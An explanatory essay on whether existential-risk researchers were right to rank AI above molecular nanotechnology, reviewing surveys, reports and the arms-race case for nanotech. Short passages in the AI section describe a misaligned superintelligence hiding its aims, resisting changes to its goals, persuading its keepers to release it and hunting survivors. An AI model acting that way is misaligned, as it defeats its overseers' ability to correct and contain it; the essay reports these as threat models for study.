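# Were existential-risk researchers right to rank AI above nanotechnology as the top risk?

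## How nanotechnology and AI were ranked, from 2002 to the present

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers have studied such risks as a distinct subject since about 2000, mostly in a few small groups. The best known was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cambridge has a similar group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). From the beginning, researchers have tried to identify the largest risks to help decide what to work on first. Some of the earliest rankings had a future form of nanotechnology at or near the top. AI has since taken that place, and nanotechnology is now rarely mentioned.

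A related term, global catastrophic risk, covers death or destruction on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A technology can seem quite likely to kill a billion people but very unlikely to kill everyone, and much of the disagreement over nanotechnology comes from this difference between the two kinds of risk.

Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is nanomaterials, such as very fine particles and coatings, which are useful because of their small size. Regulators ask whether they are toxic or pollute, and nobody in this dispute thinks they could end humanity. The feared technology is molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building large products with every atom in its intended place. Machines would do this by mechanosynthesis, forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. An assembler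 is a proposed nanoscale machine that would work this way and might also build copies of itself. A nanofactory is a larger proposed machine, perhaps the size of a desktop printer, that would turn simple raw materials into finished goods, including more nanofactories. The engineer Eric Drexler brought these ideas to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). "Grey goo" is the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world.

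A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and a misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The worry about AI is that a system could be both.

### Bostrom's list

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, set out the definition that the field still uses in one form or another, and sorted the possible disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life. The other three groups cover futures in which humanity or its successors survive but lose most of what they could have had. Within the bangs Bostrom tried to put the scenarios roughly in order of probability, and the list begins:

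1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo)
7. Something unforeseen

Bostrom's list includes nanotechnology twice, with deliberate misuse at the top and accidents lower down. The misuse could be someone releasing self-copying machines on purpose, or an arms race between states that ends in a war nobody survives. Bostrom thought accidents were the smaller worry because engineers could design against them, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He gave superintelligence a single paragraph, with the example of an AI that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing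 the person who asked.

The list gives no probabilities, and Bostrom warned that the order was meant mainly as "a basis for further discussion". It is one philosopher's rough ordering, in a paper written mainly to define a subject, so it should not be treated as a measurement that later work overturned.

Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but in the same paper Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people involved could not be sure at the time and people can only act on the probabilities they have. On this view, a later proof that assemblers are impossible would mean that researchers should stop fearing them, but it would not by itself show that they were wrong to fear them in 2002.

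### The 2008 survey

In July 2008, FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford and used an informal questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
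|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

For comparison, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 4% from all wars combined, 2% from the biggest engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear wars, and 19% from any cause.

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tie only in the last column, extinction. The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people, and twice as likely to kill a billion. Ratios of medians are crude, but the pattern is clear. The extinction figure is a fifth of the million-dead figure for nanotechnology weapons and half of it for AI, and the AI figure is the same for extinction as for a billion dead. The participants seem to have thought that nanotechnology weapons, like other weapons,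 could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors, but that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

These numbers deserve little weight, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advise taking them with a grain of salt. They do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, although a blank may sometimes have meant zero, in which case the true medians would be lower. They name two biases that probably affected the result: people give a danger a higher total probability when a questionnaire splits it into parts, and they overestimate risks that come easily to mind. Their plots of the individual answers also show wide disagreement, which the medians do not show.

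The categories also overlap. Presumably most deaths from nanotechnology weapons would happen in wars, yet the median for extinction from all wars (4%) is lower than the median for nanotechnology weapons alone (5%). Some participants may have had terrorists in mind, or may not have checked their answers against each other. Someone who expected a superintelligence to kill people with molecular machines could have counted those deaths under AI, nanotechnology, or both, because the questionnaire did not separate a danger from the tool it might use. Adding the 0.5% for nanotechnology accidents to the 5% for weapons would not show that participants ranked nanotechnology above AI, because medians of separate questions cannot be summed that way.

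Both risks had advocates at the conference. On the last morning, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence spoke about AI, and then Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) spoke about molecular manufacturing. The two talks were less than an hour and a half apart. *The End of Humanity* (2008), a dispatch by *Reason*'s science correspondent Ronald Bailey, treats these as the two dangers that could wipe out humanity, whereas the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism had conceded that theirs could not. (FHI paid Bailey's travel expenses, without conditions on the reporting.) Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when people filled in the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the talks influenced the answers.

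Bailey also reports Treder's warning that nanotechnology might lead to a world dictatorship in which "we could all be enslaved". A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if it killed nobody, but the survey counted only deaths. Several participants wrote in "totalitarian world government" as a risk missing from the list. If anything, the 5% figure understates how much existential risk the participants saw in nanotechnology, though the same may be true for AI.

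### The 2015 report

The next attempt to put numbers on both risks, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), did not rank them equally. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote it for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body concerned with threats to humanity as a whole. Stuart Armstrong, of FHI, wrote the chapter describing the twelve risks, and Dennis Pamlin, of the foundation, wrote the rest, including the chapter on probabilities.

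That chapter gives two probabilities for most of the risks. In their executive summary, Pamlin and Armstrong define an "infinite impact" as the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering without recovery, which is close to what others call an existential catastrophe. The "infinite threshold" is reached when a disaster is large enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. Over the next hundred years, Pamlin gave nanotechnology a 0.8% chance of reaching the threshold and a 0.01% chance of causing an infinite impact, and gave AI a 0–10% chance of each.

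The estimate for nanotechnology was 500 times lower than in the 2008 survey, down from 5% to 0.01%, even though "infinite impact" covers more than extinction and so should have a higher probability. Pamlin lists the survey among the sources for the new estimate, alongside works on military nanotechnology and risk communication, but shows no calculation linking the two numbers. He calls all the figures very rough and says some could change by orders of magnitude. The 0.01% is best read as expressing a judgement that nanotechnology is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

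Armstrong's chapter does give reasons, and they follow the same pattern as the 2008 answers. In it, "nanotechnology" means atomically precise manufacturing, which could let small groups build large arsenals quickly and, by making production local, weaken the trade that gives countries a reason to keep the peace. The resulting wars might bring down civilisation, but extinction would be likely only in the long term, if the survivors failed to rebuild and then succumbed to something else. Pamlin and Armstrong give little weight to grey goo, because they think people could detect mass self-copying and act against it, and because atomically precise manufacturing does not involve self-copying machines. AI threatens extinction more directly, because it would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and an AI able to bring down civilisation could also deal with the survivors.

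Doubt about whether anyone could build the machines played little part in nanotechnology's fall in the rankings. Pamlin wrote that the possible routes to atomically precise manufacturing were well documented, and that the chance of none of them working was very small. Pamlin's report is the one place where the fall shows up in numbers for nanotechnology alone, and there researchers still believed the technology could be built but no longer thought it would kill everyone.

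The AI figure is weak in a different way. Because its range starts at zero, it does not strictly rank AI above any other risk. Most of the range does favour AI, which comes out ahead on infinite impact if its true probability is above 0.01%, and on the threshold if it is above 0.8%. But the range came from very few people. Its listed sources are the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post, and Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledge that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI".

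The people Pamlin and Armstrong thank for their help include Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then CSER's executive director and also worked at FHI. The rankings from 2002 to 2015 are therefore far from independent, and largely reflect the changing views of one group of colleagues.

### Ord's estimates, and after

The best-known figures are Ord's personal estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6, with about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. AI contributes ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points of total risk, as Fodor (2020) notes in a critical review of the book.

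Ord gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology. He included it in a group called "other anthropogenic risks", which he put at 1 in 50 altogether. The group also contains dystopian scenarios, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments, so his estimate for nanotechnology alone can be at most 2%, a fifth of the figure for AI. Ord added that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Nanotechnology would rank above AI only if the AI estimate were lowered and the group's estimate raised, each most of the way to those limits, and nanotechnology accounted for nearly all of the group's risk.

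The group is not negligible, though. If five risks share a 1 in 50 chance, the largest must be at least about 1 in 250, four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war or climate change (1 in 1,000 each). He did not say which is the largest, but dystopia and nanotechnology are the obvious candidates.

Compared with the 2008 survey, these figures suggest that the ranking changed more because estimates of nanotechnology risk fell than because estimates of AI risk rose. The estimate for AI went from 5% for extinction to 10% for a wider class of outcomes, which may hardly be a change. The estimate for nanotechnology went from 5% for weapons alone to an unstated part of 2%. The comparison is loose, since the survey numbers come from a group of people and the later ones from a single author.

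Four years after the book, *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviewed how the risks had changed. The lecture covers "four of the biggest risks" (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI) but not nanotechnology. This doesn't necessarily mean that Ord ranked nanotechnology below all four. His 2020 figures put at least one of the "other" risks well above climate change and nuclear war, and the lecture omits that one too, whichever it was. A lecture about what has changed also favours risks with recent developments, and Ord had Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a pandemic and the arrival of language models to cover.

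Discussion of nanotechnology as an existential risk thinned out from about 2010, and little was published about why. The closest thing to an explanation came from people deciding where to put money and effort. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a short investigation of atomically precise manufacturing. It found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when anyone might develop it. The people its staff spoke to thought that a close observer of the field would almost certainly see dangerous capabilities coming, unless they were developed in a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, has argued that the problem is less urgent because little investment is going into the technology.

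Those are sensible reasons for a donor or a young researcher to work on something else for now. They concern when the technology might arrive and how much warning there would be. But Bostrom had put nanotechnology at the top of his list because of how dangerous it would be once somebody had it, and these reasons don't address that.

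## The case for treating nanotechnology as a leading risk

The main argument for ranking nanotechnology near the top of the list is about war. It starts from machines that can copy themselves, which Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland analyzed how such machines would affect a confrontation between armed states. From 2002 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) tried to get governments to prepare for these effects.

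### Factories that make factories

The first nanofactory would be very expensive to develop. After that, each new one would cost no more than anything else a nanofactory makes, and output could grow as fast as the factories could copy themselves.

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so estimates of its speed are guesses. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, expected portable machines that would produce their own weight in goods every day. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* puts the time for a tabletop factory to duplicate itself at one hour. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, thought that self-copying systems might need as little as fifteen minutes to copy themselves, though early ones would be slower.

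Even the slowest of these figures soon leads to enormous numbers. If a factory copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same, one factory becomes 2ⁿ factories after n days:

- after 10 days, 1,024
- after 20 days, about 1 million
- after 30 days, about 1.07 billion

Phoenix used the same example in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), on the condition that the factories have enough raw material. If each one weighs 10 kilograms, the billion factories weigh nearly 11 million tonnes and could make their own weight in weapons over the next day.

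A country that started late would fall far behind, because, as Gubrud pointed out, each lost generation of copying roughly doubles its disadvantage. At one copy a day, a country that began a week after its rival would be behind by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. At one copy an hour, a seven-hour delay would leave it equally far behind.

The lead would not last, though. Growth slows when a country runs short of matter and energy, so a rival with similar resources would catch up about a week after the leader reached that limit. A government that was ahead would know this and have a reason to use its advantage before it disappeared.

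### Cheap weapons that are hard to count

Nanofactories would also speed up weapons design, because engineers could build a prototype on the spot, test it and then build the next. Phoenix's examples of possible weapons include mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) suggests more familiar possibilities, including centrifuges for enriching uranium and new types of drone. If nanofactories could make such centrifuges, they could spread nuclear weapons as well as new kinds of weapon.

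A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and a large industrial effort, and other countries can look for both. A nanofactory would run on common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and it could fit in a room. A state might not need to keep the weapons, because it could store the designs and make the weapons overnight. Gubrud called such arsenals "virtual". Arms inspectors would then have no stockpile to count.

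Phoenix also thought it would be much easier to attack with nanofactory-built weapons than to defend against them, because of their number, variety and small scale. This claim has little support. Phoenix offered it as a judgement and listed the balance of attack and defence as unknown. An unsigned industry guide, Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, agrees with CRN about most of the dangers but leaves open whether attack or defence would be stronger.

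### Why rivals might strike first

Gubrud's argument uses two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country gains a lot by building faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country gains a lot by attacking first. The argument doesn't depend on attack being easier than defense in general. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached a rough stability because each could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Missile submarines helped because they could hide in the oceans.

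Gubrud thought rapid doubling would make crises unstable, as well as the arms race itself. He expected the oceans and near-Earth space, which no country owns, to fill with small weapons and sensors from both sides, until nothing as large as a submarine could hide. If one side then ordered all its weapons to fire at the same moment, the other side's weapons could respond only after a signal reached them, and no signal travels faster than light. The closer together the two forces were, the less time the victim would have to respond, so the advantage of surprise would grow as the build-up continued.

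Nuclear weapons might prevent such an attack for a long time, and Gubrud doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm a nuclear power safely. But he described how a country might do it, with deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of small interceptors, and insect-sized devices that quietly disable missiles. He thought the best reason to expect a race was that governments would fear a rival achieving this. He applied the same reasoning to any military production that advanced AI had fully automated. The instability therefore comes from very fast automated production, and molecular manufacturing is one way to get it.

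Treder added that two things had prevented a third world war, the certainty of nuclear retaliation and countries' dependence on one another for goods, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. Pamlin and Armstrong's report made the same point about trade ten years later. The idea of a new class of weapons also reached military readers in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006), a US Navy officer's article for *Air & Space Power Journal*.

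Umbrello and Baum (2018) gave the best reply to these arguments much later, in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*. They argue that arms races are not inevitable. Of roughly 200 countries, they count ten that have ever built nuclear weapons and only two that ran an open-ended race. They see no comparable race in chemical or biological weapons. They also think most states want precise weapons that do limited damage. If molecular manufacturing made those cheap, the nuclear powers might be willing to give up some of their warheads.

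One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, which is partly why so few countries have them, while CRN's central claim was that the new weapons would be cheap and easy to make. Chemical and biological weapons are a better comparison because they are fairly cheap. But they are also hard to use on a battlefield, and a country that fell behind in them did not have to fear losing its whole army in a day. History gives some reason to doubt that a race is certain, but it offers no example of doubling within hours or days, the feature that worried Gubrud most.

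### From war to extinction

A war of this kind could be the worst in history without being an existential catastrophe. In *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, Treder (2006) thought that a war between two countries with nanofactories could kill billions of people. Humanity might still survive such a war. Treder also thought that if only one side had nanofactories, the war might be short and leave the victor "in total command of the world". That would be an existential catastrophe only if the victor ruled badly and nobody could ever remove it.

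Gubrud described a more direct route to extinction. Very small machines are probably sensitive to radiation, so a country facing swarms of them might turn to nuclear weapons. With nanofactories, it could build hundreds of thousands or millions of warheads, along with radiological weapons meant to contaminate whole regions to stop enemy machines. The radiation would also kill living things. For this to end humanity, countries would have to enter an arms race, include radiological weapons in their arsenals, and fight a war that spread them over nearly the whole planet.

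That argument has many steps, and each is uncertain. In the 2008 survey, the median estimated probability of extinction from nanotechnology weapons was half that of a billion deaths. The arms-race argument gives little support to the extinction estimate. It supports the billion-deaths estimate much better, and it makes a strong case that molecular manufacturing, if it worked as described, would be one of the largest global catastrophic risks.

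### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Treder founded CRN in December 2002. WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006) calls the pair "a couple of volunteers", but they brought the subject to the US Environmental Protection Agency, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the 2008 conference in Oxford.

In the abstract of that conference talk, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix list the dangers as an arms race leading to global war, economic and social disruption, worldwide oppressive government, environmental damage and "radically enhanced intelligences". They say that some form of international regulation may be needed. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, discusses the same dangers. They thought molecular manufacturing might bring several risks "of global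 scope and high probability".

The low cost that makes the technology attractive also made it an economic danger. Treder asked what would happen to the steel industry, then worth over $700 billion, when anyone could make a much stronger material at home. He expected similar trouble in energy and electronics, and thought a collapse in exports could cause violence in a country like China.

Small groups were a harder problem. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that once such weapons had spread, preventing guerrillas from using them would require inspecting every cubic millimetre or constantly watching entire populations. A government able to do that would have the tools for a permanent dictatorship, so protecting against one danger on CRN's list could bring about another. Umbrello and Baum are more hopeful about small groups.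 They call a world in which a few people can cause global harm "a fragile world to live in", but they note that few groups want to destroy the world and that better sensors and vaccines would help everyone else.

CRN opposed the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal to give up the technology. Treder thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and would deny poor countries clean water, cheap energy and medicine. He also rejected waiting to see what happened. In 2003 Phoenix suggested that the safest course might be a single international programme to develop nanofactories with built-in limits on what they could make, and then distribute them widely. He warned that independent national programmes would multiply the risks.

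By 2014 Phoenix, one of CRN's founders, had changed his mind about who should develop nanotechnology. He told GiveWell that a loose public community of academics and hobbyists would be safer than a large government project, because progress would be gradual and no country would gain a sudden lead. That approach would reduce the danger of a first strike but make it harder to keep the technology from small groups. His reversal on such a basic question suggests that the case for treating nanotechnology as a leading risk settled little about what to do.

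The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's (CRN's) predictions about timing have not done well so far. Phoenix wrote in 2003 that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. He thought a successful programme would cost billions of dollars in 2003 and perhaps $100 million a decade later. He also thought a working nanofactory might follow the first assembler in well under a year. In November 2007 CRN still told visitors to its website that the next industrial revolution was "right around the corner".

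The ten years ended in 2013 without an assembler, and the thirty will end in 2033. In 2014 Phoenix still thought a secret government project could succeed in as little as ten years, but he now counted from the start of the project. Assuming there was no secret project, he estimated that about $1 million a year was being spent on molecular manufacturing. The missed date shows that CRN's more optimistic estimate of the difficulty was wrong, and CRN's urgency depended partly on that estimate. It doesn't show that nanofactories would be safe. Nanotechnology Now's guide concedes that if molecular manufacturing has not arrived by about 2050, other technologies may have advanced so far that its arrival would no longer make much difference.

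CRN seems to have faded away rather than closed. In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed the 2013 revenue of three small organisations working on the subject: about $814,000 for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, about $2,000 for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and "not available" for CRN. An archived copy of a CRN paper (Phoenix, 2005, *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*) shows that the website was still online in June 2020, with a request for donations. Two volunteers had produced much of the public argument, so the argument's disappearance from discussion is weak evidence that anyone had refuted it.

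### Drexler's change of mind about grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had warned of a different danger, that early assembler-based replicators could beat the most advanced living organisms. He compared them with early transistor computers, which soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because transistors were better devices. This argument was the basis of the grey goo scenario, and the danger of an accident became the book's best-known idea.

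In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Its main point, as Drexler (2004) summarised it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that machines that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A nanofactory could still make another nanofactory, but only if somebody supplied the right chemicals and instructions, so it could no more run wild than a printer could. The book had treated the free-living replicator as a natural product of the technology, but the paper treats it as something manufacturers have no reason to build.

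Nobody is likely to build a grey goo machine by mistake, because it would take a lot of extra work, as Phoenix explained to GiveWell. Its designer would have to shrink the factory, make it mobile, give it a small computer, and add equipment for collecting material from the environment and processing it into something usable. The machine would also have to be too small for people to clean up easily.

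Drexler and Phoenix both accepted that the laws of physics allow grey goo, and Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make it eventually. In 2003 he had warned that such machines could do far more damage than an invasive species because they would have no natural enemies, though he still thought all-out war was more dangerous. Drexler complained that the public's fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from competition between states.

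Drexler and CRN's shift in emphasis from grey goo to war fits Bostrom's list, which already put deliberate misuse well above accidents. The shift made the case for nanotechnology more believable but less clearly existential, because an arms race might leave survivors, whereas grey goo would kill everyone almost by definition.

### The argument from neglect

Another reason for working on nanotechnology is that hardly anyone else does. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made this argument as early as 2004, when its *Nanotechnology and Risk* complained that no company or government had taken serious steps to study molecular manufacturing. Even if the chance of a disaster is small, the first few people to study the risk might do more good than the thousandth person working on a larger one.

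Open Philanthropy investigated the risks of nanotechnology in 2015, mainly by talking to five people. Drexler and Phoenix thought that, with enough money and agreement on how to proceed, dangerous forms of the technology might be possible within a decade. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, thought these forms were further off. Nick Beckstead, who wrote up the investigation, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at FHI.

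Open Philanthropy accepted that the subject was neglected. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but it included no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. Open Philanthropy still thought that policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed more about whether and when anyone could build the machines. It also judged that molecular manufacturing "does not yet pose a significant risk". Phoenix could have agreed with this claim about the present, since his concern was what would happen once a nanofactory existed.

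Phoenix and Jones explained the neglect differently. Phoenix thought that leaders of the nanotechnology industry had turned against molecular manufacturing partly because they feared its frightening reputation would cost them government money. If so, the subject may deserve more attention than it gets. Jones thought that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. In that case, the lack of interest is a sign that the danger is distant.

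80,000 Hours took a position between these views. It ranks molecular manufacturing below its top priorities, but its profile of the subject says it could be among the best things to work on for someone with the right skills. The profile cites an estimate by Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, that about one full-time person was working on strategy for advanced nanotechnology in 2022, and it recommends at least two or three. Snodin also wanted two or three people spending at least half their time on it within three years. By 2022, Open Philanthropy's investigation was seven years old and had evidently brought few people into the subject. No large funder appears to have taken it up since.

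Anyone who treated nanotechnology as a leading risk would have to decide whether to slow it down or speed it up. Umbrello and Baum weighed its effects on six areas (material wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel) without quantifying them. They thought the largest benefits might come from cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the largest harms from small violent groups and from faster computers that make AI more dangerous. They tentatively judged that molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm, but said that no definite conclusion was possible. Their judgment doesn't settle how nanotechnology should rank among existential risks, because a technology can be good on balance and still be more likely to end humanity than most other human activities.

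Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 20–70%, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4–5%, though he stressed that the second figure was unstable. Leaving out futures in which transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) comes first, his figure was 1–2%. If we assume that the arrival of nanofactories would bring a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe (our assumption, not his estimate), the risk by 2040 without transformative AI would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. That would be enough to justify a few researchers, since Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a whole century, but it is far below his 1 in 10 for AI. More than half of Snodin's 4–5% comes from futures in which transformative AI arrives first and nanotechnology follows.

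## The case for ranking AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke about AI at the 2008 Oxford conference, had once ranked nanotechnology as the greater danger and wanted to build a superintelligence quickly to protect against nanotechnology. He later gave up that plan without deciding that nanotechnology was safe.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his first doubts about technology to a debate in 1997 or 1998 over whether defending against nanotechnology would be easy. Some people trusted walls of diamond-like material to protect them, but Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. During the argument, he first noticed that humanity might not survive. He decided that researchers had to develop AI at full speed, before anyone developed nanotechnology. He admits that he had already been planning to rush AI and had merely found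 a new reason.

By March 1999, Yudkowsky had estimated that humanity had at most a 30% chance of "making it", as quoted in a mailing-list reply to him (den Otter, 1999). He thought the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to a superhuman level was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. A later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, restates his 30% estimate as a chance of at least 70% that nanotechnology would cause extinction. However, the 30% was the chance of surviving all risks, not just nanotechnology.

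Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan for creating intelligence greater than human, called nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and war was among the arguments that had convinced him. He thought that, at the pace of the time, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, ten years before AI. He proposed bringing AI forward to 2010, or preferably 2005, because he thought more effort could speed it up fairly easily. He also suggested planning self-sufficient space stations in case nanotechnology came first.

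In late 2002 Yudkowsky looked again at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have been fatal. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he had mistakenly assumed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too smart to go wrong (Yudkowsky, 2008, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*).

He gave up that premise. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) still worried that nanotechnological weapons would be easier to make than defences against them. He still hoped that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, but now only if somebody had deliberately made the AI safe.

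The nanotechnology war he had forecast did not happen, which counts against his earlier ranking. But this cannot explain why he changed his mind, because in 2002 the deadline for his forecast was still thirteen years away.

### An opponent that adapts

If a weapon fails, somebody has to work out why and try again, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could do that itself. It could also hide its aims until it was ready to act, and then go after any survivors.

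den Otter had made a version of this argument in 1999. He told Yudkowsky that nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and that he was underrating the threat from minds far beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky (1999) answered the same day, drawing the opposite conclusion from the same difference. A superintelligence might turn out to be kind, he wrote, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". Whether a mind makes a danger better or worse depends on how likely that mind is to be friendly, and this is what Yudkowsky changed his view about three years later.

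In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued against assuming that a superintelligence would be friendly to humans. It could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. One with that goal would resist attempts to change it, because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Even if it could communicate only by text, it might persuade its keepers to release it.

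AI differs most clearly from nanotechnology in accidents. In a war, people would be using the nanotechnology weapons, and people also adapt. But most human attackers want to survive, fear retaliation, and have little reason to keep killing once they have won. An AI that was indifferent to people would lack most of those reasons to stop. This supports ranking AI higher as a cause of extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about which technology is more likely to kill a billion people. Exceptions on the human side include a group that wants everyone dead, or a war whose fallout kills people its planners never meant to attack.

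The argument also assumes that an advanced AI would have lasting aims of its own, which Drexler disputes.

### Which technology should come first

Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list in 2002, but in the same paper he argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He thought a superintelligence could give advice on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, though it would make it much easier to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, which some people might consider a better route to superintelligence.

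A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% chance, and that a well-made superintelligence would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology.

- If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both dangers. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%.
- If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%.

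Swapping the two estimates makes nanotechnology the more dangerous technology. The total risk is still 14.5% if nanotechnology comes first, but only 5% if superintelligence does. The case for building superintelligence first is therefore stronger when nanotechnology is the greater danger. In 2002, Bostrom could consistently hold that nanotechnology was the greater danger and that superintelligence should come first, so his argument about the order is no evidence that AI is more likely to cause extinction.

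Success in AI safety would help with other risks too, which is a reason to work on it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a strong form of this idea as an objection to its own call for wider preparation. On that view, people need to prepare now only for the challenge of alignment, which is making sure that an AI has the goals its makers intend, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other challenges.

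An AI can have the goals its makers intend and still be dangerous to everyone else. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might serve only the people who built it, and he expected it to be able to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". An obedient AI could help its owners start the kind of war Gubrud feared.

### From hurry to caution

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed can conflict. In the example with AI risk at 10% and nanotechnology risk at 5%, hurrying to build AI first is safer than letting nanotechnology come first only if the AI risk stays below 14.5%.

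In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still argued that a superintelligence would reduce many of the risks that humans create, but he had become less keen on developing it quickly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, he judged the risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. If he had still thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of extinction, and likely to arrive soon, he could hardly have considered waiting so safe.

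Bostrom now makes a case for speed again, but mainly because of illness and old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

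(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

In a second model, the risk falls as safety research advances. If it falls by a tenth of its value each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the capability quickly, then being ready to pause before using it fully.

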